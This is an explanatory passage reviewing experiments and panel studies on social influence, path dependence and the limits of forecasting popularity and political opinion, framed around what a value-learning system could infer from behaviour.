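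### Do false leads last in experiments?

Van de Rijt reanalysed six studies in which researchers made an option look popular when it was no better than the alternative, and often worse. The best known is Solomon Asch's experiment from the 1950s, in which actors gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant spoke. In another, by Goeree and colleagues, participants saw one coloured ball and guessed which of two urns it came from, after seeing the guesses made before theirs. The table gives his estimates for the five studies that didn't involve Music Lab.

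| Choice | Earlier share | Share among people who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong line, after unanimous wrong answers | 100% | 37% |
| Wrong line, after one person had answered correctly | 87.5% | 9% |
| Wrong urn, large majority | 90% | 77% |
| Wrong urn, smaller majority | 64% | 57% |
| Petition with over a million signatures, against one with under 100 | 99% | 52% |
| Project with four early donations, against one with none | 100% | 89% |
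| Project with four early donations, against one with one | 80% | 66% |
| One of two identical wines | 100% | 66% |
| Wine tainted with vinegar, against one without | 88% | 17% |

In every row, popularity influenced people too little to sustain itself. The urn result is striking because participants earned money for correct guesses and, according to cascade theory, should have followed the crowd. They gave their own ball more weight than was optimal under the theory, so their guesses continued to provide information to later participants.

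The sixth study was Music Lab's experiment with an upside-down chart, which swapped the counts of 24 pairs of songs. In 20 pairs, the swap favoured the song with less independent appeal. In all 20, the more appealing song then gained on the other.

Most of these figures cover only a first step, which isn't enough to rule out lock-in. On the S-shaped curve with $b = 4$, for example, an option with a 99% share gets 97% of new choices. Its lead seems to be fading, but its share then settles at 96%. Van de Rijt recognised that none of the earlier experiments had run long enough to settle, and ran a longer one.

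The experiment had 5,068 participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who chose between two options on each of seven questions. The questions covered topics including wallpaper, modern art, music and fictional presidential candidates. The pairs were deliberately hard to choose between. Among people who couldn't see earlier choices, the less appealing option in each pair got 31% to 41% of the vote. The main group saw counts that gave this option a false head start of about 93%.

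The first 100 people in this group chose the falsely popular option about half the time, the next 100 chose it somewhat less often, and most of the remaining 3,000 or so chose the other option. All seven false leads disappeared. The early responses suggest that $s$ in the linear model was only about 0.3.

But false leads last in some other experiments. Gelastopoulos and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call the marginal majority effect, a sudden jump in an option's chance of being chosen as it moves from just behind to just ahead. Suppose that at a tie, an option gets 45% of choices and its rival gets 55%, so the gap $d$ is 0.1, and that the jump $M$ is 0.2. The option then gets 35% of choices when it is just behind and 55% when it is just ahead, which is enough to hold a narrow lead. Gelastopoulos and colleagues proved that lock-in is possible whenever $M$ exceeds $d$. In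 this example, the probability of lock-in is at least 13%.

They tested the rule on three experiments with 57 questions in all. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one trial on 28 of the 29 questions where the estimated jump exceeded the difference in appeal, but on only 5 of the 26 where it didn't. The other two questions had too little data. The less appealing option never finished ahead on van de Rijt's seven questions, sometimes did on 30 trivia questions, and often did in an experiment on political opinions. The main analysis used the same data to estimate the jumps and to count the lock-ins. Some trials also had only 100 participants, so a few of these leads might have faded later.

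Under this rule, an early lead might have locked in if van de Rijt's contests had been slightly closer. His closest pair split about 41 to 59, which makes $d$ about 0.19, and the largest jump on his questions was 0.17. Path dependence should therefore be most common where the options have similar independent appeal. That limits how many people end up with an option they wouldn't have chosen alone, but it doesn't always limit the harm, because a minority may have a great deal at stake even when the split is 51–49.

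### Did Music Lab correct itself?

The original Music Lab worlds started with no false leads, but we can still check whether they moved towards independent appeal. In a 2022 handbook chapter, van de Rijt split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half, and measured how closely the song ranking in each half matched the ranking among people choosing alone. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* as a human benchmark for similar cascades among language models.

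| Experiment | Correlation, first half | Correlation, second half | Worlds where it rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (weak influence) | 0.633 | 0.773 | 8 of 8 |
| List (strong influence) | 0.575 | 0.660 | 7 of 8 |

Sampling error alone keeps these correlations below 1. Van de Rijt estimated that people choosing alone would have produced a second-half correlation of 0.79 in the grid experiment and 0.75 in the list experiment. The grid worlds had almost reached 0.79, while the list worlds were still about 0.09 below 0.75. In the one world that moved the wrong way, a song that did only moderately well elsewhere beat the song that came first in every other world, and did so in both halves.

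Hashemi and colleagues also compared how well the choices of a world's first 30 visitors and the songs' independent appeal predicted later market shares. The early choices predicted them better in the list worlds, while independent appeal did so in the grid worlds. Although most list worlds were correcting, their first few visitors had an unusually large influence.

These results are compatible with the unpredictability that Salganik and colleagues measured, because their measure compares each song's share across worlds, while the halves test compares the order of the songs. Popularity can exaggerate a small difference in appeal by different amounts in different worlds without reversing the order. Van de Rijt accepts that this happened in Music Lab, but expects the order to become predictable in the long run. The order may be enough for a system that only needs to know which songs people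 prefer.

### Copying what to try

Popularity and appeal would move closer together if everyone followed the chart, perhaps because, as Krumme and colleagues argue, the chart affects only which songs people try.

Their model is a Pólya urn with an extra step. A song's chance of a listen depends on its position on the screen, the appeal of its title and its downloads so far. The listener then downloads it with a fixed probability that differs from song to song, and only a download adds a ball to the urn. A single parameter sets how much the titles count. It acts as a number of imaginary downloads that the songs start with, divided among them according to the appeal of their titles. The best fit was 900 for the grid and 200 for the list. Each world ended with about 1,000 real downloads, which then made up about half of the total in the grid and over 80% in the list.

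Good songs can recover because people listen before deciding whether to download. Suppose two songs have 150 and 50 downloads, but 40% of people who hear the leader download it, compared with 50% for the challenger. If listens follow downloads, 100 new listens split 75 to 25 and produce 30 downloads for the leader and 12.5 for the challenger. The challenger had 25% of the old downloads but gets 29% of the new ones, so it slowly catches up.

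In Krumme and colleagues' long simulation of the list experiment, downloads rose from about 39 to 51 per 100 listens, so the simulated listeners more often found songs they liked. But the market also became more unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.69.

### The order on the page

The challenger's recovery also depends on how the website arranges the songs. Suppose the top position doubles a song's chance of being tried. In the same invented example, the challenger starts with 25% of downloads.

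| Order of songs | Challenger's share of new listens | Challenger's share of new downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25% | 29% |
| Most downloaded first | 14% | 17% |
| Highest download rate among listeners first | 40% | 45% |

The listeners and their tastes are the same in every row, but the challenger falls further behind when the website sorts by popularity and quickly catches up when it sorts by how often listeners download what they hear.

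Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, studied this in an experiment with 1,621 people and ten science stories. Each person chose a story to read and then decided whether to recommend it. The experiment presented the stories in four ways, with four parallel worlds for each. Two showed how many recommendations each story had, and sorted the stories either by that number or by "quality", the share of a story's readers who recommended it. The other two showed no recommendations and sorted the stories by quality or at random.

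When the website sorted stories by popularity, a different story came first in each of the four worlds, and in two of them relatively few of the winner's readers recommended it. When it sorted by quality and still displayed recommendations, one of two similarly good stories came first in each world, and unpredictability was significantly lower ($p < 0.01$). Hits still occurred under quality sorting with visible recommendations, where the winning story took 35% of recommendations on average, compared with 50% under popularity sorting and 19% with a random order and no recommendations displayed.

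But the design probably made the improvement look larger than it would be on a real website. The researchers estimated quality by pooling readers from all 16 worlds, whereas a real website has only one history to use. Every world that sorted by quality also used the same order at any given moment, which alone would make the worlds more alike. The experiment was also too small to tell whether quality sorting had removed all the unpredictability that visible recommendations cause. The researchers calculated that comparing quality sorting with random order would need 16 worlds for each arrangement instead of four.

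Other studies also point to attention. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) describes two of them. In an experiment by Hogg and Lerman, an item's position mattered twice as much as social influence. Antenore and colleagues found no effect of social influence in an experiment with only ten songs, few enough for people to try them all. But Epstein and colleagues' own experiment used pictures of computer-generated animals, which people could judge at a glance, and visible votes still made the winners unpredictable. More popular animals also appeared larger, so attention may still have played a part.

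Hiding popularity isn't always best, either. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2018) simulated a market of 1,000 items in which some choices followed quality and the rest followed popularity. When the choices based on popularity went mostly to the few top items, the ranking settled too early on a worse order. When they were spread more widely, average quality was highest with about 30% of choices following popularity, because a modest amount of copying helped people find good items that others had already discovered.

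### Is the unpredictability inherent?

Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that unpredictability is "not an inherent property of social influence", and they are right that a designer can reduce it. But they overstate the role of ordering when they describe Music Lab as a website that sorted songs by popularity. Only the list experiment did so. The grid experiment showed songs in random order, and visible counts still made popularity less predictable.

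Forecasting has a real limit for a given crowd, menu and website, but a different page layout would change that limit without changing anyone's tastes. The unpredictability is a property of the whole market, including its design, so it isn't good evidence that the listeners' own preferences are unstable.

In principle, a machine could use the crowd's influence to work out those preferences. In van de Rijt's example, 55% of people choose option A when they see that it has a 95% share, and 45% do when they see a 75% share. If the response is linear, a 20-point fall in visible popularity lowers support by 10 points, so $s$ is 0.5. Extending the line to remove the crowd's influence gives option A an independent appeal of 15%. The machine would need a record of what each person saw and chose. Real responses may also be curved. With complete copying, the method can't recover independent appeal,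 because $a$ drops out of the equation.

### Where correction fails

Self-correction requires that people can see the less popular option, can choose it without penalty, and don't value it less for being unpopular. Van de Rijt lists several settings where one of these conditions fails.

An early lead can last when people have limited access to the alternatives. Shops stock what sells and newspapers cover people who are already famous, so many people never come across other options. Van de Rijt tested an extreme version of this with another group of participants. Each person could choose only from the options picked by two randomly selected predecessors. If both had picked the same option, the computer recorded that choice automatically. The less appealing option kept its lead on two of the seven questions, those about elections and green ideas.

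A short calculation shows why a lead lasts so much more easily under this rule. Let $x$ be the leader's share and $f$ the chance that someone who sees both options picks the leader. The leader's chance of getting the next choice is then

$$x^2 + 2x(1-x)f$$

which is at least $x$ whenever $f$ is at least one half. When everyone sees both options, a leader with a 93% share needs 93% of new choices to keep it. Under the restricted rule, it needs only half of the people who see both. In the main experiment, the first 100 people chose the false leader about that often.

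Network effects keep a leading option ahead because it becomes more useful as more people choose it. People may all prefer a rival messaging app and still stay on the one their friends use. The usual test of independent appeal is then a poor guide to what people want, because each person's preference depends on what others choose. A system would have to ask people about switching together, as well as switching alone, to learn that they would rather all switch.

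Sanctions can hide preferences altogether. If neighbours or employers punish people who break a norm, many will follow it while privately wishing it would disappear, and each new follower makes it look more popular. A system that learned only from behaviour would wrongly infer strong support for the norm, and more data of the same kind would increase its confidence in that conclusion.

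## Are political and moral opinions as dependent on chance?

Choosing a song to download has low stakes. A system meant to serve human values would also need to know what people think about taxes, abortion or raising children. Chance may affect those opinions less, because many people already have convictions that an early lead for one side couldn't change. But many people also care what their own party thinks, which gives them a reason to follow others that Music Lab's participants didn't have.

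### Ten worlds and two parties

*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) applied the parallel-worlds design to politics. The researchers ran two experiments with 4,581 Americans in total, half Democrats and half Republicans. Each experiment had ten worlds of about 230 people, and both used the same 20 statements, on subjects such as robot lawyers, banning cryptocurrencies and whether life will be better in 100 years. The researchers chose statements on which, in earlier tests, people had few settled opinions and the parties barely differed.

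In two of the worlds, people answered without any information about earlier answers. In the other eight, they could see which party's supporters had agreed more often so far, but not by how much. The statement appeared in blue if Democrats had agreed more often and in red if Republicans had. People were then reminded of their party ("As a Democrat...") and asked for their own opinion.

In the first experiment, which had 2,271 participants, people sided with their own party's earlier majority 62% of the time when they could see the parties' positions and 51% of the time when they couldn't. The difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who agreed grew from about 10 percentage points to between 21 and 29.

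The parties took different sides in different worlds. In one world, most Democrats endorsed a statement about students' character and most Republicans rejected it, while the reverse happened in four other worlds. Macy and colleagues report such reversals on 13 of the 20 issues. Averaged over all issues and pairs of worlds, the party more likely to agree differed between the two worlds 49% of the time, about as often as if a coin toss had decided it in each world.

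The first ten people to respond in a world were a good guide to what followed. The gap between the parties among those ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone after them. The gap among people answering alone correlated at only 0.18 with the gap in the worlds where people could see the parties' positions. (The paper also gives 0.43 for this second correlation, when comparing the two experiments. The first ten respondents are the better guide on either figure.)

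### How much of this is sampling error?

A reversal means little if the parties hardly differ. Suppose that 2 percentage points more Democrats than Republicans would agree with a statement if everyone answered alone. Sampling error alone would make two worlds of 230 people each differ in which party agreed more 47% of the time. With a true gap of 10 points, this would happen 12% of the time. The 49% reversal rate is therefore weak evidence by itself. Macy and colleagues found a lower rate among people answering alone, but they show it only as a bar on a chart, without the number.

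The size of the gaps is better evidence. In a world of 230 people, the standard error of the gap between the parties is about 6.6 points. The average gap in the worlds with visible party positions was around 25 points, nearly four times as large. If the parties had been equally keen on every statement, gaps of that size would have been rare.

Macy and colleagues also compared the gap on each issue across worlds. It differed by an average of 28 points when people could see the parties' positions and, they report, by 0.6 points when people answered alone. The second figure can't be the same kind of average, because the researchers got it by repeatedly splitting 463 people at random into two halves, and sampling error alone would make the halves differ by about 7 points on a typical issue. They may have let positive and negative differences cancel out. A fairer comparison is 28 points against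 about 7, which is still a large effect.

The count of 13 issues probably leaves out small reversals. Disagreement on an issue is greatest when the eight worlds split four against four, in which case 16 of the 28 pairs of worlds disagree, or 57%. An average of 49% over 20 issues is therefore possible only if worlds disagree on at least 18 of them. Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed the data and counted any lead, however small. On 19 of the 20 issues, the party less inclined to agree when people answered alone was the one more inclined to agree in at least one world.

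The correlation of 0.18 also needs careful interpretation. The researchers had chosen issues on which the parties barely differed, so the independent answers gave little basis for prediction, and much of the small difference they did show came from sampling error. The independent answers would probably have been much more predictive on an issue that already divided the parties.

Even a real reversal between the parties can leave overall public support unchanged. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans agree in one world, and the figures are reversed in another, half of the public agrees in both. Macy and colleagues found that both parties' majorities switched sides in 20% of comparisons and that only one party's did in 40%. Overall support could easily change when only one party switches. But a system faces less uncertainty in estimating how many people support a policy than in estimating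 which party supports it.

### When people think about the issue first

The second experiment, with 2,310 participants, turned the survey into a game. Participants who could see the parties' positions started by choosing whether ideology, history or popularity was the most likely explanation for their own party's position. All participants then predicted which party would be more likely to agree in a separate survey, with a chance to win $100, and finally gave their own opinion.

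The researchers expected the game to strengthen social influence, but the game weakened it. People who could see the parties' positions went against them in 38% of their predictions, and their own opinions then tended to follow those predictions. The independent answers became the better predictor of the final gap between the parties.

| Correlation with the final gap between the parties | Survey | Prediction game |
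|---|---|---|
| Gap among the first ten respondents | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Gap among people answering alone | 0.18 or 0.43 | 0.69 |

Macy and colleagues suggest that having to explain a party's position drew attention to the issue and away from what others had said. This is plausible, but the game changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered. The game does show that the influence of early respondents depends on how researchers ask the question, even with the same issues and people from the same pool. A system could use this by asking people to think about an issue before asking for their opinion.

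### Did the design make reversals more likely?

Van de Rijt's false leads faded because every choice against the leader made the lead look smaller. Macy and colleagues deliberately prevented this by showing participants the same colour whether their party was ahead by 1 point or by 50, so a few dissenters made no visible difference. They compared the first, middle and last third of respondents and found no sign that the worlds were becoming more alike.

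They defend the display as realistic, since people often know which party supports a policy without knowing by how much. That seems right for many issues. But the experiment tested opinion under only one kind of information, and some of the leads might have faded if the display had shown exact percentages.

We also don't know whether people's opinions really changed. Someone who knows nothing about licensing jurors may reasonably trust their party's judgement, or may just want to be loyal to their party in a survey that reminded them of it. The participants answered only once, so we can't tell whether they would have given the same answer a month later. If they were mostly being loyal, a machine could learn their stable preference for siding with their party, even though it couldn't predict which side the party would take.

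Social influence could also be stronger outside the experiment. Participants didn't talk to each other, and no politicians or journalists campaigned on the issues. Macy and colleagues mention that many ordinary Republicans changed their minds about wage and price controls after President Nixon introduced them in 1971. The early mover in that case was a president, whose position would have been easier to find out than the answers of ten strangers.

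### One vote and twelve signatures

Field experiments avoid some of these problems because participants don't know they are taking part. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor worked with a website where users share news stories and vote on each other's comments. They randomly assigned more than 100,000 comments to start with one false upvote, one false downvote or no false vote, according to the review *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*.

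The false upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised comments' final ratings by 25% on average. The false downvote attracted more downvotes, but also enough extra upvotes to cancel them out. The false upvote raised ratings for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those on economics, IT or general news.

A system that learned from these ratings would overestimate how much people liked any comment that happened to get an early upvote. Adding ratings from more readers wouldn't necessarily fix this, because they would see the inflated score too. But people were rating comments rather than policies, and someone can upvote a well-written comment without sharing its politics.

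Van de Rijt and colleagues tested more costly kinds of support in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (2014). They donated to 100 of 200 new, unfunded Kickstarter projects. According to SUNY, the university system where van de Rijt worked, 70% of these projects then attracted other donations, compared with 35% of the other 100. University College London's press release, *Unique online experiments find success really does breed success*, gives 39% for the projects that didn't receive the initial donation. Stony Brook University reports that larger initial gifts didn't lead to more success.

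The researchers also added 12 signatures to 100 of 200 petitions on Change.org. At least one more person signed 66% of these petitions, compared with 52% of the others. With only 100 petitions in each group, a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The extra signatures also had no significant effect on the rate at which people signed. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment in 2016 with 400 petitions that differed only in tightly controlled ways. This time the effect was clear, and the more signatures they added, the more people signed.

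These experiments show that a small accident can change how much support a proposal appears to have, but not that it changes anyone's political views. The extra signatures may have persuaded people that a petition was worth their time, and many of those who signed may have already agreed with it. A petition's signature count is therefore a poor measure of how many people support its cause.

### Do people keep their opinions?

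All of these experiments measured what people did on one occasion. Panel studies ask the same people the same questions over several years, so they can show whether individual opinions last.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Each person answered three times over four years, at some point between 2006 and 2014. Kiley and Vaisey compared two models of how someone arrives at an answer $y_t$ in round $t$:

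$$\text{settled:}\quad y_t = U + \nu_t \qquad\qquad \text{updating:}\quad y_t = y_{t-1} + \nu_t$$

In the settled model, each person has a fixed baseline $U$, and $\nu_t$ is a temporary influence, such as a mood, a news story or a misread question. In the updating model, $\nu_t$ permanently changes the person's position. If someone answers 2 on a five-point scale and then answers 4 two years later, the settled model predicts 3 next time, the average of the two answers, while the updating model predicts 4.

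Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation:

$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\,\big[\varphi\,y_2 + (1-\varphi)\,y_1\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\beta$ measures how well the first two answers predict the third. If people answer at random each time, $\beta$ is 0. The weight $\varphi$ is 0.5 if the first two answers are equally informative, as in the settled model, and approaches 1 if only the second matters.

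For most questions, $\varphi$ was between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 of the 183, Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change. They illustrate the result with a question about whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second rounds. If all of these changes had been temporary, about half of those people, or 129, would have given their new answer again in the third round, compared with the 147 who did.

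Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, had changed their minds for good. This estimate looks about half as large as it should be. If $x$ of the 257 people changed permanently and half of the rest repeated their new answer by chance, then $x + (257 - x)/2 = 147$, so $x$ is 37, or 1.6% of the sample. Lasting changes still seem rare after this correction. Kiley and Vaisey's highest estimate for any question was 5%, and doubling it would still leave at least nine people in ten without a lasting change.

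The method can miss some changes in opinion. Random errors in people's answers push $\varphi$ towards 0.5, so an opinion that is changing can look settled. A shift that moves everyone equally in the same direction affects only $\alpha$, so it doesn't count as updating either.

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), Vaisey and Kiley returned to the same questions with a method that makes fuller use of all three answers. They analysed the three panels separately, which gave 536 comparisons. The settled model fitted better in 71% of them, the updating model fitted better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. An even simpler model, in which the population's average answer also stays the same, fitted acceptably in 83% of the comparisons.

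Four years may be too short to see people change. In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Lersch (2023) used six long-running panel studies and found strong evidence that people permanently change their attitudes and values as they move through life. These changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers also fluctuated considerably from year to year. A system could therefore rely on someone's considered answers for a few years, but probably not for a lifetime.

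### Which opinions are settled?

Results from the American panels vary widely by topic. Each percentage in the table is the share of comparisons in which Vaisey and Kiley's method favoured one model. The other entries come from Kiley and Vaisey's earlier study.

| Topic | Pattern among American adults |
|---|---|
| Trust in other people | Settled in 91% of comparisons |
| Gender and family | Settled in 89% |
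| Civil liberties | Settled in 86% |
| Abortion | Consistent answers and mostly settled |
| Being liberal or conservative | Settled after about age 30 |
| Legalising marijuana | Consistent answers, with little lasting change |
| Gay rights | Lasting change on all six questions |
| Party identification | Very consistent answers, but lasting change at all ages |
| Government spending | Inconsistent answers, with some lasting change |
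| Racial stereotypes | Answers too inconsistent to classify |
| Religious activity | Updating in 50% of comparisons |

Many moral opinions, though not all, are among the most settled. The public debated gay rights intensely in these years, and leading politicians changed their positions. Some people also permanently changed their minds about premarital sex, and about abortion in cases of rape or poverty, although these questions received no unusual attention at the time.

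Public opinion can also change even if individuals don't change their minds. Support for legalising marijuana rose considerably, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute this mainly to younger people replacing older ones. A system that had learned each person's view correctly could still be wrong about the public 20 years later.

The answers on government spending pose a different problem, because they can change even when people's preferences don't. The survey asks whether the government spends too much, too little or the right amount, so someone who always wants the same level of spending should change their answer when the budget changes. A system would have to ask how much people want the government to spend to tell this apart from a change of mind.

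A settled opinion isn't necessarily a strong one. Vaisey and Kiley point out that people with a settled baseline may still give different answers from one round to the next. The model even fits someone who has no opinion and answers at random, so $\beta$ matters as well as $\varphi$. If $\beta$ is high and $\varphi$ is near 0.5, a system can learn what someone thinks by averaging their answers. If $\beta$ is near zero, the average may reflect only guesses.

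### Could settled opinions have turned out differently?

The panel studies and the parallel worlds measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A panel follows people through a single history. If chance had led Democrats to support a policy and Republicans to oppose it, and both had then kept their views, a later panel would show those views as settled. Macy and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary surveys, which may predict the answers of another sample from the same population but not those of a second population that started out identical.

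Some evidence counts against extending their result to every political opinion. If people took most of their views from their party, those views should change at least as much as their party loyalties do. Kiley and Vaisey found that party identification changed more than whether people considered themselves liberal or conservative, and more than most of their views on policy. This suggests that people more often choose a party to fit their general outlook than change their outlook to fit their party. But the General Social Survey mostly asks about long-standing issues, on which people have had years to make up their minds. The experiments covered new issues, where most people may have only a party's position to guide them. Macy and colleagues accept that strong religious, cultural and ideological commitments shape opinion on subjects like abortion.

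A machine can learn an opinion that someone has held for 20 years by asking them, even if their party could easily have taken the other side. But on an issue that few people have thought about, today's answers may not predict what people will think once the parties take sides.

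## How much popularity can be forecast in advance?

Outside experiments such as Music Lab, researchers have no parallel worlds to compare. To find out how much of an item's popularity was predictable, they have to build the best forecast they can and then work out how much of the remaining error is due to chance.

### Skill, luck and the best possible forecast

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, describe success as a mixture of skill and luck. They use "skill" very broadly, for all the stable attributes that help an item succeed, including its quality and its appeal in a particular setting. Luck is whatever randomness has nothing to do with those attributes. If $S$ is success and $Q$ is skill, the share of variance left once skill is known is

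$$F = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(S|Q)]}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}, \qquad F = 1 - R^2$$

$R^2$ is a standard measure of how much variance a forecast explains. It is 1 if every forecast is exactly right and 0 if the forecasts do no better than always guessing the average. The $R^2$ in this equation is the highest that any forecast based on skill alone can reach. The numerator is the irreducible error from the start of the report when the forecast can use only skill.

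Here is the calculation for two invented items from a longer menu, in four parallel worlds.

| Item | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | Average | Variance across worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.00625 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.00375 |

If these four worlds are equally likely and are the only possible ones, the best forecast is 0.20 for A and 0.10 for B. Each forecast is 0.05 from the overall average of 0.15, so the variance between items is 0.05², or 0.0025. The variance within items is the average of the last column, 0.005. Luck therefore accounts for 0.005 of the total variance of 0.0075, so $F$ is two thirds and the best possible $R^2$ is one third.

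If the market had run only once, we might have seen World 2, where B was twice as popular as A. We could not have learned from the sales figures that this was unusual.

$R^2$ also depends on which items are compared. Adding an item C that gets a share of 0.50 in every world raises the best possible $R^2$ from 33% to 90%, although A and B are as hard to forecast as before. A high $R^2$ can therefore come from a few obvious winners, even when close contests are hard to forecast.

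### Forecasting retweets

Nobody can rerun Twitter, so Martin and colleagues looked for signs of a limit on forecasting by checking whether forecasts stopped improving as they added information and by running simulations whose rules they knew.

For the first, they collected 852 million tweets that 51 million people posted in February 2015, each linking to one of 100 popular English-language websites. They tried to predict how many times other people would retweet each one by the end of March, using only information available when it was posted. They fitted their models to the first three weeks of tweets and tested them on the last week.

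| Information used | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Content, such as the website, the topic and how well the same link had done before | Below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers and age of the account | About 0.2 |
| Everything, including the user's past success | 0.42 |
| Everything, for the 183 million tweets with complete data | 0.48 |

The average number of retweets on a user's last 200 tweets alone predicted a tweet's popularity almost as well as all the features combined. Adding the tweet's topic, or how well it matched the user's usual subjects, barely improved the prediction.

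These results are weak evidence of what people like. The model's measure of skill includes audience size, because a user's past success depends heavily on how many people see their tweets. Someone with a million followers may get more retweets for a dull article than someone with 50 followers gets for an excellent one. A system could therefore predict nearly half of the variance in retweets with almost no information about readers' tastes.

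The content information was also crude. The researchers worked out each link's topic from the words in its title, and their models didn't use the article's text or pictures. This may partly explain the low figure for content.

### Right on average and wrong in most cases

An earlier Twitter study by Bakshy and colleagues (2011) also found that a user's past success was by far the best predictor. According to Martin and colleagues, its best model had an $R^2$ of only 0.34 for individual cascades, the chains of retweets that grow from a single tweet. But its forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 between predicted sizes and the average size of the cascades that followed.

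Imagine 1,000 posts with a forecast of 10 retweets each, and another 1,000 with a forecast of 20. In the first group, 50 posts get 200 retweets and the rest get none. In the second group, 100 posts get 200 retweets and the rest get none. The averages are 10 and 20, exactly as forecast, so $R^2$ for the averages is 1. But no post got 10 or 20 retweets, and $R^2$ for individual posts is less than 0.01.

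Martin and colleagues take good calibration as a sign that at least some of the remaining error is due to chance. This is weak evidence, because a forecaster can be well calibrated and still ignore useful information. For example, forecasting 15 retweets for each of the 2,000 posts would also be right on average, but someone who had read the posts might have picked out many of the 150 successful ones.

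Forecasting errors on individual items matter more for some decisions than for others. A city that wants to know how many of next year's 1,000 petitions will attract wide support needs only a calibrated forecast. If it has to act on one petition before anyone has signed, accuracy on average is much less useful.

### What perfect knowledge would allow

For the second approach, Martin and colleagues simulated cascades on an artificial network of 7 million people that resembled Twitter. Each item had a fixed appeal, defined as the average number of people each sharer passes it on to. They combined 10,000 starting users with 800 levels of appeal and ran each combination 1,000 times, which made 8 billion cascades. Runs of the same combination start from identical conditions, so any difference between them is due to luck.

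When all items had the same appeal and the forecaster knew it exactly, the best possible $R^2$ was 0.93 at the levels of appeal that best matched Twitter and came close to 0.965 at lower levels. Since the items were identical, these high figures must come entirely from differences between the people who posted them. This is like the jump in $R^2$ when item C joined A and B.

The limit fell quickly when items differed in appeal. With an average appeal of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 15% of that average, the limit was only 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew every item's appeal and who had posted it. Martin and colleagues suggest that this happened because more appealing items produce larger cascades, whose sizes also vary more from run to run, so they add more unpredictable variance than predictable variance.

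Errors in judging appeal also lowered the limit. For items with an appeal of 0.30, $R^2$ fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error in the estimate grew from 20% to 30%. But the researchers describe all the items in this test as having the same appeal, and a forecaster who knew that could ignore the estimates without losing accuracy. The drop presumably comes from treating each noisy estimate as exact.

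The simulation shows that popularity can be unpredictable even with perfect knowledge of the items and the people who post them. We shouldn't rely on the exact figures, though. Martin and colleagues call their model a dramatic simplification, and the simulated users have no tastes of their own, so every contact is equally likely to pass on a given item, whether it is a recipe or a political speech. On a real network, some of the apparent luck would depend on which of a user's followers like recipes, and a forecaster might know that.

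### Watching how things start

All of these forecasts are made in advance, and forecasts that use early results are usually much better. A film's opening weekend, for example, is a good guide to its total earnings, but it comes too late to help anyone decide which film to make.

Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, argued that researchers should follow cascades as they grow and keep predicting the next stage. They studied 150,572 public Facebook photos with at least five reshares, and used the first five to predict whether each photo would reach ten. About half did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

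| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The photo and its caption | 55.8% |
| The original poster and their audience | 63.7% |
| The pattern of links between the people sharing it | 67.1% |
| The people who reshared it | 73.0% |
| The speed of the first views and reshares | 78.0% |
| Everything | 79.5% |

The speed of the first few reshares predicted a photo's spread far better than the photo itself did. Predictions also improved as the number of reshares grew. It was easier to tell whether a photo with 25 reshares would reach 50 than whether one with five would reach ten. Among photos that eventually had at least 100 reshares, forecasts of which would be reshared most kept improving steadily with each extra reshare observed.

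Cheng and colleagues also looked at 983 photos that many different accounts had uploaded. Some copies of a photo spread much further than others, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.787. But after seeing the first few reshares of ten copies, the researchers could identify which one would spread furthest in 49.7% of cases, compared with 10% by guessing. These copies weren't true parallel worlds, because the accounts had different audiences and some people probably saw more than one copy. Still, the result shows that an item's popularity can depend very little on the item itself and be fairly easy to forecast once it starts to spread.

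Comparing the 79.5% with the 0.48 from Twitter can't establish that Facebook is more predictable, because the forecasters had different information and were answering different questions. The choice of measure can also make a forecast look good or bad. Fewer than 3% of the cascades in the Twitter study reached ten retweets, so someone who always predicted "fewer than ten" would be right more than 97% of the time without knowing anything about the tweets. Hofman and colleagues reanalysed the Twitter data with a single simple model. A researcher could call its predictions extremely accurate under one reasonable choice of measure and data, but under another it left 60% of the variance unexplained.

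A value-learning system can often track changes in preferences that it can't predict. A streaming service doesn't have to predict in January which song will be popular in June if it can update its suggestions every day. Tracking helps much less when a decision is hard to reverse, such as which of two railway lines to build. It can also extend a lead that a song gained by luck, because a system that follows early growth will correctly predict that the song will do well and may then recommend it to more people.

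### Could a better model do better?

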